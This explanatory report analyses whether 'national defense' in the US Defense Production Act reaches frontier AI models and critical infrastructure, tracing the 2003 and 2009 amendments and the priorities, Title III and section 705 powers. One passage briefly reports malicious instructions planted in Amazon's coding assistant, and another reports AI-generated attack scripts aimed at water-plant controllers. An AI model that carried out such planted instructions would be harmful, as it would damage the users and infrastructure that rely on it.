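# Whether "National Defense" in the US Defense Production Act Reaches AI Systems and Critical Infrastructure

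## What is the Defense Production Act, and what depends on "national defense"?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a US federal law that lets the President direct, finance and question private industry for "national defense". Under it, the government can make a manufacturer fill a military order ahead of its other orders, lend a mining company money, or demand a firm's records. Presidents have used it for bombers and missile defenses, and also for face masks, hurricane relief and natural gas. The Act's reach depends on how it defines "national defense". Congress has widened that definition repeatedly, most recently in 2003 and 2009, and it is an open question whether it covers companies that build advanced artificial intelligence.

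The Act began as a Korean War measure. The War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942 had given the executive broad control over industry during the Second World War, but much of that authority lapsed after 1945. When war broke out in Korea in June 1950, President Harry Truman urged Congress to legislate again, arguing that military and economic preparedness were inseparable, as Neenan and Nicastro recount in their Congressional Research Service report *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023). The Act became law on 8 September 1950.

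The original Act had seven titles. It let Truman put defense orders first, requisition property, fix wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control credit. Bell notes in *Defense Production Act 1950 2020* that the Act needed renewal every year and that Congress cut back its powers even during the war. In 1953 Congress let four of the seven titles lapse, including the one on requisition, so the Act today gives no express power to seize a company's property. Congress has renewed the rest more than fifty times, and most of it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

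### The three live titles

Title I of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) lets the President compel companies to produce, through two powers in section 101(a). The priorities authority lets the President require a company to accept a contract and perform it before any other. The allocations authority lets the President decide how materials, services and facilities are shared out, and on what conditions. The President can use either power only to the extent he or she deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

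The priorities authority works through rated orders. A government buyer marks a contract with one of two ratings, DO or DX. If a company has an ordinary civilian order and a DO-rated order for aircraft parts and can't deliver both on time, it must ship the aircraft parts first. A DX-rated order for a missile program would go ahead of both. The company must also pass the rating down to its own suppliers. The power covers any company the President finds capable of doing the work, whether or not it has ever sold to the military, but it does not cover employment contracts. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A company that delays a customer's order to comply owes that customer no damages.

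Most priority ratings are routine. Neenan and Nicastro report that the Department of Defense writes one into virtually every eligible contract as a standard clause. Russell (2025), in *Defense Production Act*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of Congress, reports over 2.5 million ratings between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, nearly all for military goods and services. The total is approximate because the Department of Defense estimated its share from the number of prime contracts it had signed. Civilian uses are far less common. The Department of Homeland Security placed about 1,500 ratings in the same period, nearly half of them to get supplies to places recovering from natural disasters.

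Allocation is far rarer. Officials issued one allocation order in those years, in April 2020, to control the distribution of scarce protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. It was the first since the end of the Cold War. Congress also set a higher bar for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the most intrusive form of this power. The President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market.

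Title III lets the government support companies financially to secure industrial capacity or supplies that are essential to, or will aid, the national defense. The government can make or guarantee loans, buy goods or promise to buy them, pay subsidies, and install equipment in private plants, but companies don't have to accept the money. Before the government buys or commits to buy under section 303, the President must normally determine in writing that the item is essential to the national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the purchase is the most cost-effective way to get it. The President can waive these steps in a declared national emergency, or to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense capability.

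The sums have grown quickly. Russell counted 222 investments worth about $3.2 billion over the seven years, plus one $410 million loan to a vaccine and medicine maker. The Department of Defense requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Title VII contains the Act's definitions and several powers, two of which matter for AI. Both depend on the term "national defense." Section 705 lets the President gather information needed to administer the Act, whose purposes are defined by that term. Section 708 lets the President sponsor agreements among companies after finding a possible threat to the national defense.

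Under section 705, the President can demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person or company. Congress expressly included studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, so the government can question a company even if it has not placed an order with it and does not plan to. An official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no adequate data already exist elsewhere in government. If a company asks the government to keep information confidential, the government cannot publish it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defense.

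Section 708 deals with antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to coordinate. The President must first find that circumstances may directly threaten the national defense or the programs that prepare for it. Companies may then draw up a voluntary agreement under government supervision, which can take effect only if the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose. Anyone later sued under the antitrust laws for carrying out the agreement can raise it as a defense, but must prove that the conduct fell within it.

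In the most recent use, the White House's *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (11 June 2026), President Donald Trump found that bottlenecks in munitions production met the test and delegated the power to the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, told Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, that this would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude".

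### What counts as "national defense"

The definition stands in section 702(14). It covers:

- programs for military production or construction
- programs for energy production or construction
- military assistance to any foreign nation
- critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation
- homeland security
- stockpiling
- space
- any activity directly related to these
- emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law
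- critical infrastructure protection and restoration

Congress defined two of these items further. Critical infrastructure means systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", so vital that their degradation or destruction would have a debilitating effect on national security, including economic security and public health or safety. Homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks in the United States, reduce the country's vulnerability to them, limit their damage and recover from them. Critical infrastructure is the broader of the two because its definition does not depend on the cause of the harm.

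Nearly everything on the list is a kind of program or activity. Steel, computer chips and masks are not on it. The government puts a priority rating on an order for steel because the steel serves a listed program, such as Navy shipbuilding. Strictly, then, whether AI is "within" national defense depends on whether a program under one of these headings needs an AI system or has to protect something from one.

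The definition thus gives a President a good deal of room, which is the main complaint of the Act's critics. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favored industries. Neenan and Nicastro also describe the expansion, but without criticizing it. They write that the powers now extend beyond military needs to natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies.

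### Who holds the powers

Congress gave almost all of these powers to the President, who has passed most of them on. The governing document is the White House's *Executive Order 13603* (2012), in which President Barack Obama divided the Title I powers among six departments according to the resource involved:

| Department | Resources under Title I |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | Food, livestock, farm equipment and fertilizer |
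| Energy | All forms of energy (shared with Interior since September 2026) |
| Health and Human Services | Health resources |
| Transportation | Civil transportation |
| Defense | Water |
| Commerce | All other materials, services and facilities |

The Department of Defense is by far the heaviest user of priority ratings, but it holds the Title I power in its own right only over water. For nearly everything else it buys, it uses the Department of Commerce's authority and follows that department's rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System.

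Obama added a second step, which bars departments from using the Title I powers until a cabinet secretary has determined in writing that the program promotes the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that determination for military programs, stockpiles and space, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all other programs. If the government wanted priority for equipment to protect telephone networks from sabotage, for example, Homeland Security would certify the program. The priority rating would be issued under Commerce's rules, because telephone equipment belongs to no other department on the list.

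An order for an AI model would probably go through the same process. No department has explicit responsibility for software or computing, so Commerce would hold the power by default, provided that a model counts as a material, a service or a facility. Defense would make the written determination if the purpose was military, and Homeland Security would make it if the purpose was to protect critical infrastructure. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), the latest amendment to the 2012 order, gave the Department of the Interior a role in the energy powers but did not change Commerce's residual authority.

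The head of any agency that buys for the national defense can use most of Title III, but the President must personally make the written determination for section 303 purchases. Agencies that hold powers under Titles I and III can also issue subpoenas under section 705 to support the use of those powers.

These arrangements bind the departments much more than they bind the President. The requirement of a written determination for each program comes from Obama's 2012 order, not the statute, and the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. A President can also bypass the order. In the White House's *Executive Order No. 14387*, the President personally found that elemental phosphorus and glyphosate-based herbicides met the scarcity test for civilian materials, and gave the instructions that followed "notwithstanding" the 2012 order.

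### Frontier AI models, and two separate questions

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, analyze intelligence reports and answer questions about chemistry, whereas an older military system might only have picked out vehicles in photographs. A handful of private companies build these models and decide who may use them and for what.

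A government might want several things from such a company. It might want access to the model for its own work, perhaps ahead of other customers. It might want information about how the company trains and tests its models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, January 2024) reported that developers would begin sending the government their safety test results. The government might also want changed terms, so that the company drops restrictions on how the government may use a model. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the ultimatum that the Pentagon gave the AI company Anthropic in February 2026 against the background of such a demand. Or the government might want restraint, and order a company to delay or withhold a model that officials think is dangerous.

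Whether the Act "applies to AI" is two questions, though people often argue about it as one. The first is whether AI, or a program that depends on it, falls within the definition of national defense. The second is which of those demands the government may lawfully make if it does. A "no" to the first question would rule out nearly all of them, because the Act's powers all depend on the definition, but a "yes" would still leave the second question open.

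Even when a good is within the Act's scope, the President's power over it may be limited, as with energy. The definition of "national defense" names energy production, and in section 106 Congress designated energy a "strategic and critical material". But the same section says that this designation gives the President no new authority over the mandatory allocation or pricing of fuel, and section 105 bars the President from rationing gasoline among classes of end-users without the approval of Congress.

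Congress wrote no such special rules for AI, so the answer to the second question depends on the general wording of each power, which fits some of the four demands better than others. Section 705 expressly covers reports and records, so it supports a demand for information. A demand for access resembles an ordinary rated order, at least where the company already sells the same service to others. A demand for changed terms is harder to support, because section 101 covers accepting and performing contracts and does not mention rewriting a product or the conditions of its sale. An order to hold a model back would have to rest on something like the allocations authority, which Congress designed for distributing scarce goods.

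## How did the definition change after 11 September 2001?

Congress widened the definition of "national defense" twice after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In December 2003 it added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and in September 2009 it added homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. Congress did not change the definition in 2001, although people often date the widening to that year. The dates matter for AI because they help locate evidence of what Congress meant. The most useful discussion took place at a Senate hearing in June 2003, where three senators asked about computer, payment and telecommunications networks.

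### The definition before the attacks

In 1950 Congress defined national defense by who was doing the work. The term covered the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense", along with activities under the Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949, a law on military aid to allies. *Mission Critical* (Nicastro, 2024), testimony to a House subcommittee, quotes the full text. The definition was partly circular and set few limits on what a defense agency could count as its work.

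Over the following decades Congress turned this into a list of programs. The main steps, from Nicastro's testimony and the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, were these:

| Year | Law | Change to "national defense" |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Act of 30 June 1953 | Added construction, military assistance to foreign nations and stockpiling; dropped the reference to the 1949 aid law |
| 1970 | Public Law 91-379 | Added space |
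| 1992 | Public Law 102-558 | Rewrote the whole section, leaving a one-sentence list |
| 1994 | Public Law 103-337 | Added emergency preparedness under Title VI of the Stafford Act |
| 2003 | Public Law 108-195 | Added critical infrastructure protection and restoration |
| 2009 | Public Law 111-67 | Added homeland security, and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations |

Energy is an exception to this sequence. In 1980, Congress designated it a strategic and critical material and added to the Act's declaration of policy that defense preparedness required secure domestic energy supplies. Both changes were outside the definition, and the Code lists no 1980 amendment to section 702. The 1992 definition included energy production, next to military production. It was much like today's list, but without disasters, terrorism or civilian infrastructure.

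The 1994 amendment took the definition beyond that list, and it turned out to matter a good deal after 2001. Karan Bhatia, a Commerce Department official, explained why at the June 2003 hearing, whose transcript is the Senate Banking Committee's *Reauthorization of the Defense Production Act* (2003). Emergency preparedness, he told the senators, includes what the government does before a disaster as well as during and after it. Commerce had relied on the 1994 wording to support several security programs after the attacks:

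- the FBI's Trilogy program, which upgraded the bureau's communications and data processing nationwide
- explosive detectors for more than 400 commercial airports
- a seven-year, $1 billion program of information technology services for the new Transportation Security Administration

The government was therefore already using priority ratings to get computer systems for counterterrorism before Congress added a word about infrastructure or homeland security.

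### What Congress did in 2001

Congress renewed the Act in 2001, which may be one source of the mistaken date. But work on the renewal had begun before the attacks. The Senate Banking Committee's *Reauthorization of the Defense Production Act* (2002) records a subcommittee hearing held on 27 June 2001. The renewal moved the Act's expiry to 30 September 2003 and did not change the definition. The U.S. Code lists no amendment to section 702 between 1994 and 2003.

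The other likely source is the USA PATRIOT Act, the broad counterterrorism law that Congress passed in October 2001. Section 1016 defined critical infrastructure, but it did not amend the Defense Production Act or give the President any new power under it. Other legislation can adopt the definition by citing it, as did the proposed Defense of United States Infrastructure Act of 2021, printed in the Congressional Record.

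When Congress amended the Defense Production Act in 2003, it wrote its own definition of critical infrastructure instead of citing the PATRIOT Act's. The two are similar, but the 2001 definition covers systems "physical or virtual" whose "incapacity or destruction" would be debilitating, while the 2003 one covers systems "physical or cyber-based" and refers to their "degradation or destruction". The 2003 definition may be slightly easier to meet, since a payment network that runs badly is degraded even if it is not incapacitated.

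On 31 October 2001, a few days after the PATRIOT Act became law, Senator Robert Bennett of Utah wrote to President George W. Bush to ask what role the Defense Production Act had in critical infrastructure. He told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2003 that he still had no clear answer. In the meantime, Congress had passed the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which created the Department of Homeland Security. David Paulison, who ran the department's preparedness division, testified that the law authorized the use of section 708 agreements for planning and sharing information about critical infrastructure. That authorization did not settle whether the government could put infrastructure orders ahead of others.

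### The 2003 amendment

The Bush administration did not ask the Banking Committee for a wider definition. Its witnesses wanted a five-year renewal, a higher spending limit for radiation-hardened electronics, permanent legal protection for companies that break other contracts to comply with the Act, and a clarification of the power to study industries. They thought the existing text was enough for infrastructure. Bhatia said Commerce's lawyers had concluded that the 1994 wording already allowed programs to protect critical infrastructure, including preventive ones.

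Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey was concerned about the systems that move large payments between financial institutions, and about the telecommunications networks they run on. Some of those networks had turned out after September 11 to have too little backup. He asked whether the government could use the Act to get companies to build spare capacity before an attack, when they had no commercial reason to do so. Paulison was confident that the Act covered rebuilding after a catastrophe. He believed it also covered building spare capacity in advance, but said he would need to do some research.

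Bennett, who described cyberterrorism as his "almost obsession", gave the most specific example, a hypothetical in which disgruntled employees of a major bank sabotage the entire financial sector's data networks and disable the backups. The one company that makes the "key hardware and software necessary to restore the critical data points" has so many military and commercial orders that it cannot deliver for six months. Bennett asked whether the President could use the Act to make the company fill the banks' orders first. Paulison said he hated hypothetical questions, but answered "yes, we could do that". When Bennett asked, he also said he would advise the President to treat the cyber world as seriously as energy. Suzanne Patrick of the Defense Department called Bennett's scenario a "perfect example" and added another, in which hackers cause a defense contractor to lose its designs or the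 use of its machine tools.

This exchange is the best evidence that the people behind the 2003 amendment had software in mind, since Bennett, who raised the example, went on to sponsor the amendment. But the evidence is limited. Paulison had only just taken over responsibility for the Act at his department and was answering on the spot, three months before the committee adopted any wording. The example also involved ordinary commercial software that its maker already sold and would only have to deliver to different customers first.

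The committee adopted Bennett's amendment in September without dissent. Government Executive's *Senate banking panel speeds defense production bill to floor* (2003) described its purpose in physical terms, as giving priority to work such as rebuilding power plants and vital transportation facilities after a terrorist attack. The committee's chairman, Richard Shelby, said that terrorism had become a "central focus" of security planning and that this meant protecting critical infrastructure. The Senate Banking Committee's formal explanation, *Defense Production Reauthorization Act of 2003*, covers the whole bill in four pages. The Congressional Record (2003) lists it among the measures reported on 30 September, the day the Senate passed the bill, so it came too late to inform much debate.

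The House took up the Senate's bill on 15 October, after the Act had expired. The House had started its own work in March, when members disagreed over whether to renew the Act for three years or five, according to Government Executive's *House panel seeks to reauthorize Defense Production Act* (2003). The Senate added the infrastructure wording later. Peter King of New York, who managed the bill on the House floor, gave examples of why the Act was needed, including a hurricane, an earthquake, a biological attack by terrorists, and troops in Afghanistan and Iraq waiting for equipment.

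King and Carolyn Maloney, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, then had a formal exchange about what the new words meant, a common way for members to leave guidance for officials and courts. According to their remarks in the Congressional Record (2003), the government may use all of the Act's powers to protect and restore critical infrastructure. King said there may have been "some confusion" about this under past administrations, and that the new language "ends any debate". The remarks also say that the government may use the priorities and allocations powers in section 101 to help private owners and operators directly. Under that reading, a utility or a bank could get priority for its own orders even if the government was not the buyer.

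The two chambers still had to agree on another part of the bill, a study of the side deals that foreign governments demand when they buy American weapons. Bush signed the bill on 19 December 2003, and the infrastructure section in U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2003* (2003) is word for word what the House had approved in October. In *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Reauthorization Act of 2003*, Bush (2003) described the law as extending powers to support the armed forces and "meet important civil needs".

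It is hard to say whether the amendment expanded the Act or only clarified its existing reach. King and Maloney presented it as removing doubt, which fits what Commerce's lawyers had said in June. On that view, Congress was confirming a power the President had held since 1994. But the 1994 text depends on the disaster-relief law, so an official relying on it has to connect the program to emergency preparedness. After 2003, an official could cite critical infrastructure alone. This matters for a program such as strengthening the security of a bank's software, where nobody is preparing for a particular emergency.

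Section 4 of the same law also added the sentence on industry studies to section 705, a change that attracted less attention but matters for AI. Commerce had asked for it and called it a minor clarification. The department already sent surveys to companies under section 705, and Bhatia gave the example of a study of the textile and apparel industry that Congress had requested. He said the purpose was to assess the industry's health and inform Congress or the Defense Department of any problem. Nobody at the hearing discussed using the power to monitor product safety.

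### The 2009 amendment

Congress next changed the definition on 30 September 2009, in a law that also renewed the Act for five years. The law replaced "military assistance to any foreign nation" with "military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation, homeland security".

The four aims in the Act's new definition of homeland security were goals that Paulison had already listed for his department in 2003. With this definition, Congress made the department's mission one of the purposes for which the President could use the Act.

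Several smaller edits in the same law loosened the Act's ties to the military. According to the U.S. Code, Congress changed "domestic defense industrial base" to "domestic industrial base", removed the definition of an "essential weapon system", and let the President identify critical equipment of any kind, where previously the Secretary of Defense had identified military equipment. The Act's opening findings also changed. In 2003 Shelby quoted a finding about the industrial and technological base and "national defense requirements". By October 2009 the first finding in U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* listed natural disasters and terrorism alongside military conflicts, and another called for protecting and restoring domestic critical infrastructure in emergencies.

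The law's supporters in the Senate made a different case for it. Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who had chaired a hearing in May on manufacturing and credit, argued in Quality Magazine's *Senate Passes Defense Production Act Reauthorization* (2009) that the loss of factory jobs endangered military readiness. Vote Smart's *Defense Production Act Reauthorization Of 2009* records him saying on the Senate floor that the Act could help maintain critical supply lines while manufacturers were struggling to borrow. Christopher Dodd, the Banking Committee's chairman, agreed. These arguments explain why the two senators wanted to keep and strengthen the Act, but they are weak evidence of what Congress meant by "homeland security", and they include nothing like Bennett's questions about a failed network.

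The definition has not changed since 2009. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) lists that year's amendment as the most recent. A 2023 amendment to the same section only made companies in Australia and the United Kingdom eligible for Title III support. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would add public health emergencies to the definition, according to Legis1 and the Congressional Research Service.

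### How much the debates can settle about AI

No senator or witness mentioned artificial intelligence at the June 2003 hearing, nor did anyone in the House debate that October, so there is no direct evidence of what Congress intended for it. The hearing and the debate do help with some narrower questions.

It is difficult to argue that the Act covers only physical goods and physical threats, because Bennett asked about software by name, officials from two departments accepted his example, and Congress then put "cyber-based" into the statute. If a power company needed an AI system to find and repair weaknesses in its network, an order for that system would be much like the one Bennett described. Corzine's questions suggest that the company would not have to wait for an attack, although Paulison's answer on that point was tentative.

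The debates are much less helpful to someone who wants to use the Act against a dangerous model. In every example that members and witnesses gave, the government wanted more detectors, radios, backup circuits or repair software, or wanted them sooner. The danger came from terrorists, hackers, insiders or the weather. Nobody described a case in which the product was the threat and the government wanted the company to withhold it. An advocate could reply that "protection" is a general word, and that Congress defined critical infrastructure by how much harm its loss would cause, without tying it to a list of known threats. That argument rests on the text, and the history neither confirms nor refutes it.

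The legislative history also offers little evidence on whether an AI model could itself be critical infrastructure. Members of Congress discussed finance, telecommunications, energy and transportation, which the country already clearly depended on. The 2003 definition names no sectors, which leaves room for new ones, but members did not discuss how a new technology would qualify or who would decide.

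Some of the same senators worried about officials stretching the Act. At the June 2003 hearing, Shelby criticized Presidents Clinton and Bush for using it in 2001 to keep natural gas flowing to California, whose energy crisis he blamed on the state's own policies. He accepted that the Act covered energy but doubted that a problem of that kind was "within the spirit let alone the letter" of the law. He distinguished "priorities for defense" from a general industrial policy, which he said made many senators nervous. Three months later, his committee approved the infrastructure amendment without dissent.

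## Do the statute's words cover software and AI models?

The Act's definition of national defense covers software, but not AI in general. The same model can be covered when a power company uses it to balance its grid, but not when a student uses it to revise for an exam.

Several of the Act's powers apply only to "materials", "services" or other categories that Congress defined separately. For those powers to cover a model or its weights (the file of numbers that training produces and the model runs on), the model or weights must also fit one of those categories.

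### How the definition is built

The list in section 702(14) runs from "programs for military and energy production or construction" to "any directly related activity", and a second sentence adds emergency preparedness and infrastructure protection.

The words "programs for" appear only in the first sentence of the definition. To use the military heading, an official has to point to an organized effort, such as building a fleet of drones. A general wish to stay ahead of China in AI would not be enough. Infrastructure protection is in the second sentence, so on a literal reading it qualifies without a program. The difference is small in practice, because Obama's 2012 order requires departments to name a program in either case before they use Title I.

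"Any directly related activity" clearly extends the military heading. If the Pentagon is building an AI system to track missiles, then training and testing the model are directly related activities. It is harder to read the phrase as extending infrastructure protection, which the statute mentions only in the next sentence. That order may be an accident, since Congress added the second sentence piece by piece in later amendments. In either case, "directly" limits the phrase. Training a model for the general public is only remotely related to military production, even if the Army might buy the model next year.

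### Terrorism and other causes of harm

The Act's definition of homeland security has four parts, and each mentions terrorism or terrorist attacks. Congress wrote that the term "includes" these efforts, so the list is not formally complete, but reading an unrelated fifth purpose into it would be a stretch. A gang that uses an AI tool to extort money from a hospital is not committing terrorism in the ordinary sense. Neither is a foreign intelligence service that copies a telephone company's records, and a pipeline shutdown that an AI system causes by mistake is not an attack.

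Infrastructure protection can cover all of these cases, whatever the cause, if the hospital, the telephone company and the pipeline are vital enough to qualify. Homeland security requires some link to terrorism, so infrastructure protection is the more useful heading for AI, particularly early in an attack, when investigators often don't know who is responsible.

### When is a system "critical infrastructure"?

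The PATRIOT Act refers to "virtual" systems and the Defense Production Act to "cyber-based" ones, but the difference matters little for AI because a model in use easily fits either word. "Virtual" is perhaps the better description of a model's weights, which have no physical form of their own. "Cyber-based" suggests a system that runs on computers, though the Defense Production Act does not define the term.

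The two laws also describe the harm differently. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a paper from an AI policy advocacy group, quotes section 1016 of the PATRIOT Act, which requires that the loss of the system have a debilitating effect on security, economic security, public health or safety, or a combination of these. The Defense Production Act requires a debilitating effect on national security, and gives economic security and public health or safety as examples. The list is "not limited to" those two, so other harms can count, but each must amount to a harm to national security.

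The Act does not define "national security", so Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, used dictionaries and ordinary understanding to conclude that it means protecting a nation's sovereignty, safety and critical interests from threats. Mehra's definition includes defending power grids and communication networks against cyberattacks, but excludes trouble that affects only one region or industry, unless the effects on defense are national. Mehra therefore thinks Trump went too far in 2020 when he treated meat-processing plants as critical infrastructure, because people could eat other food.

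The example also illustrates "so vital". Whether a system is vital in this sense depends on how badly the country would manage without it, and therefore on whether there are substitutes. Millions of people can use a system every day without its meeting that test. The consequences must be severe ("debilitating"), but they can follow from limited damage to the system itself ("degradation").

All of this concerns what would happen if the system stopped working properly, not what someone could do with it when it works well. The ability to break into banks therefore does not make a model critical infrastructure. The banks are the infrastructure, and the model matters because they need protection from it. Critical infrastructure is also what suffers the damage in section 708, which has a faster procedure for agreements after "an event that degrades or destroys critical infrastructure".

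### The official list of sectors

The federal government also recognizes certain sectors as critical infrastructure. AI is not one of them, as ARI noted in August 2026 when urging the President to designate it. Information technology, communications and energy already have that status, so parts of the AI industry may fall under an existing sector. A data center's fiber connections, for example, could count as communications.

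The absence of AI matters less than one might expect. The definition in section 702(2) does not refer to any official list, and the government's test for new sectors is more demanding than the statute. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure from attack, proposed four conditions in 2021:

- the sector's assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society
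- disruption would have debilitating effects
- existing rules and policies do not adequately manage its risks
- designation would bring useful coordination

Only the condition about disruption resembles the Act's definition of national defense. A vital sector could still fail to qualify because other regulators already oversee it adequately. The Act's definition can also include fields that are not critical infrastructure sectors. It names space, but according to ARI, a 2023 proposal to make space such a sector has not succeeded.

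If the President designated AI, that would be useful evidence that losing it would be debilitating. But it wouldn't show that every model is vital, just as the energy sector's designation doesn't make every gas station vital.

### Five routes into the definition

AI could fall under "national defense" as part of a military program, as critical infrastructure, as a tool that protects infrastructure, as a threat to infrastructure, or through the data centers and power it needs.

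The military route is the strongest. ARI says Deputy Secretary of War Steve Feinberg made Palantir's AI system, the Maven Smart System, a "program of record" in 2026, which gives it an established place in military procurement. That makes it an especially clear example of a "program". Even Mehra, who opposes using the Act to regulate AI, would let the President use it to fund autonomous weapons and AI tools for battlefield decisions. But Congress wrote "military production or construction", not "military operations", so the case is weaker for an ordinary chatbot that officers use to summarize emails than for a model inside a weapon. An official would have to argue that the chatbot supports production or is directly related to it.

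Treating AI itself as critical infrastructure is the weakest way to bring most of today's models under the Act. The best argument for it is that many products depend on models made by a handful of companies. ARI argues that a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon's official coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error.

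That episode shows how a compromised AI product could do damage in many places at once. But the Act's definition concerns particular "systems and assets", while ARI's argument is mostly about the whole sector. If one company's model fails, many customers can switch to a competitor's or go back to working without one. The case is much stronger for a model that directly controls something vital and has no ready replacement. It would also be stronger if banks, hospitals and utilities came to depend on the same model and gave up their older systems.

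The statute's words fit AI used as a protective tool almost as well as AI in a military program. "Protection and restoration" naturally includes buying software that finds weaknesses in a water company's network or helps restore it after an attack. Such a purchase is close to the software order that Senator Bennett described in 2003. Because the water system is vital, the model itself does not have to be. The government already treats frontier models as protective tools. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, a recent executive order promotes access to cybersecurity tools, and to some frontier models "where appropriate", for infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals. Mehra goes further and would allow the President to require developers to train and test their models to counter attacks on critical infrastructure.

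The first of the threat route's two parts is easy, because a program to defend infrastructure against attackers who use AI is a program to protect infrastructure. In August, Starks (2026) reported in *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn* that hackers were using AI-generated scripts to target Siemens industrial controllers, small computers that run equipment in places such as water plants. Better controllers for those plants would clearly qualify. So would most work against computer attacks generally. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, cites official guidance that the priorities and allocations powers can be used against "cyberattacks".

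It is less clear whether "protection" also includes restraining the company that made the AI. In ordinary English it can. A town protects its reservoir by fencing it, and also by stopping a factory upstream from dumping chemicals. But almost anything can damage infrastructure. If the possibility of harm were enough, a President could treat the sale of shovels as a matter of national defense because people cut cables with them. A sensible reading would require a closer connection, such as evidence that a particular model makes serious attacks on infrastructure much easier.

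The Act's opening findings also support a narrower reading. They refer to protecting infrastructure "under emergency conditions", which sounds more like keeping services running than supervising software developers. The Act's definition contains no such limit, and a finding does not override a definition, but the finding is some evidence of what Congress meant by "protection". On their own, the statute's words clearly cover defending infrastructure against AI, but whether they also cover restraining an AI developer is arguable.

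The power supply is the easiest part of a data center to bring under the Act's definition of "national defense," which covers energy production and construction even without a military purpose. *Trump's DPA Play*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have already made formal determinations under the Act about shortages of grid equipment. Data centers rely on the same transformers and substations as the rest of the grid. ARI warns that losing one could take an AI facility offline for months, because most such facilities have only short-term backup power.

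The data center itself needs a separate justification. It can qualify through its work if it processes military intelligence or runs a payment network, but a data center that generates holiday videos probably can't, however much electricity it uses. Nor does a program for electrical transformers bring an AI company's model into the definition of "national defense" just because the model uses the power.

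### Baker's case that the Act applies to AI

*A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021), a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the fullest argument for a broad reading. James Baker, a law professor and former judge, concluded that the Act "applies to the constellation of technologies known as AI". He wrote well before the present disputes over frontier models and was mainly interested in whether the United States could mobilize its AI industry in a crisis.

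Baker argued that AI development needs hardware, data, talent, algorithms and computing capacity, so a law that can secure these and direct them toward national security is important for AI. He acknowledged that Congress wrote the original Act with steel and tanks in mind. But Congress had since amended it to cover critical infrastructure and critical technologies, which in his view took it well beyond the traditional defense industry.

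He then suggested that the government might use Title I to secure enough capacity for general-purpose chips, because chip companies were increasingly designing chips for particular products. It might also claim priority for cloud computing in a crisis. Section 101(c), a separate power to maximize domestic energy supplies, might help it get electricity to server farms. Under Title III, it could support an American maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only one company, in the Netherlands, then made those machines. The government could also promise to buy labeled data for training military or intelligence systems.

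The government could also use Title VII. Section 705 would let it survey the AI industry and try to forecast major advances, and he noted that the Commerce Department had not published an assessment of American AI since 1994. Section 710 would let experts work for the government without pay. Section 721, the basis for reviewing foreign investments, already applied to deals involving chip and communications companies.

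Baker did not want the government to use all of this at once. He thought the allocations authority might suit an emergency, such as a war or a decisive AI advance by another country. He also expected resistance, writing that AI was "a universal capacity" rather than a defense function or a weapon, and that many AI companies had never been part of the defense industry. The first of the six legal challenges he expected was that the government had gone beyond the traditional need for "national defense". He urged policymakers to resolve such doubts before a crisis, preferably through legislation.

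His case is persuasive for the things that go into AI. Chips are products, cloud computing is a service, and both are easy to connect to a military or infrastructure program. But he did not work through section 702(14) phrase by phrase, and hardly any of his examples involve a finished commercial model. He showed that the government can use the Act to get AI, and the things AI is made from, for a listed purpose, much as it can use the Act to get steel. That does not mean the government may treat whatever an AI company does as national defense.

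Lawfare, a website on law and national security, took a similar position in a 2026 analysis. It said that the Act "already applies to AI", because the Biden administration had used it to require reports from AI companies, but that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories fit a dispute about AI safeguards "awkwardly". Biden's use of the Act is good evidence of how his administration read it but weaker evidence of what the words cover, since a President can misread a statute.

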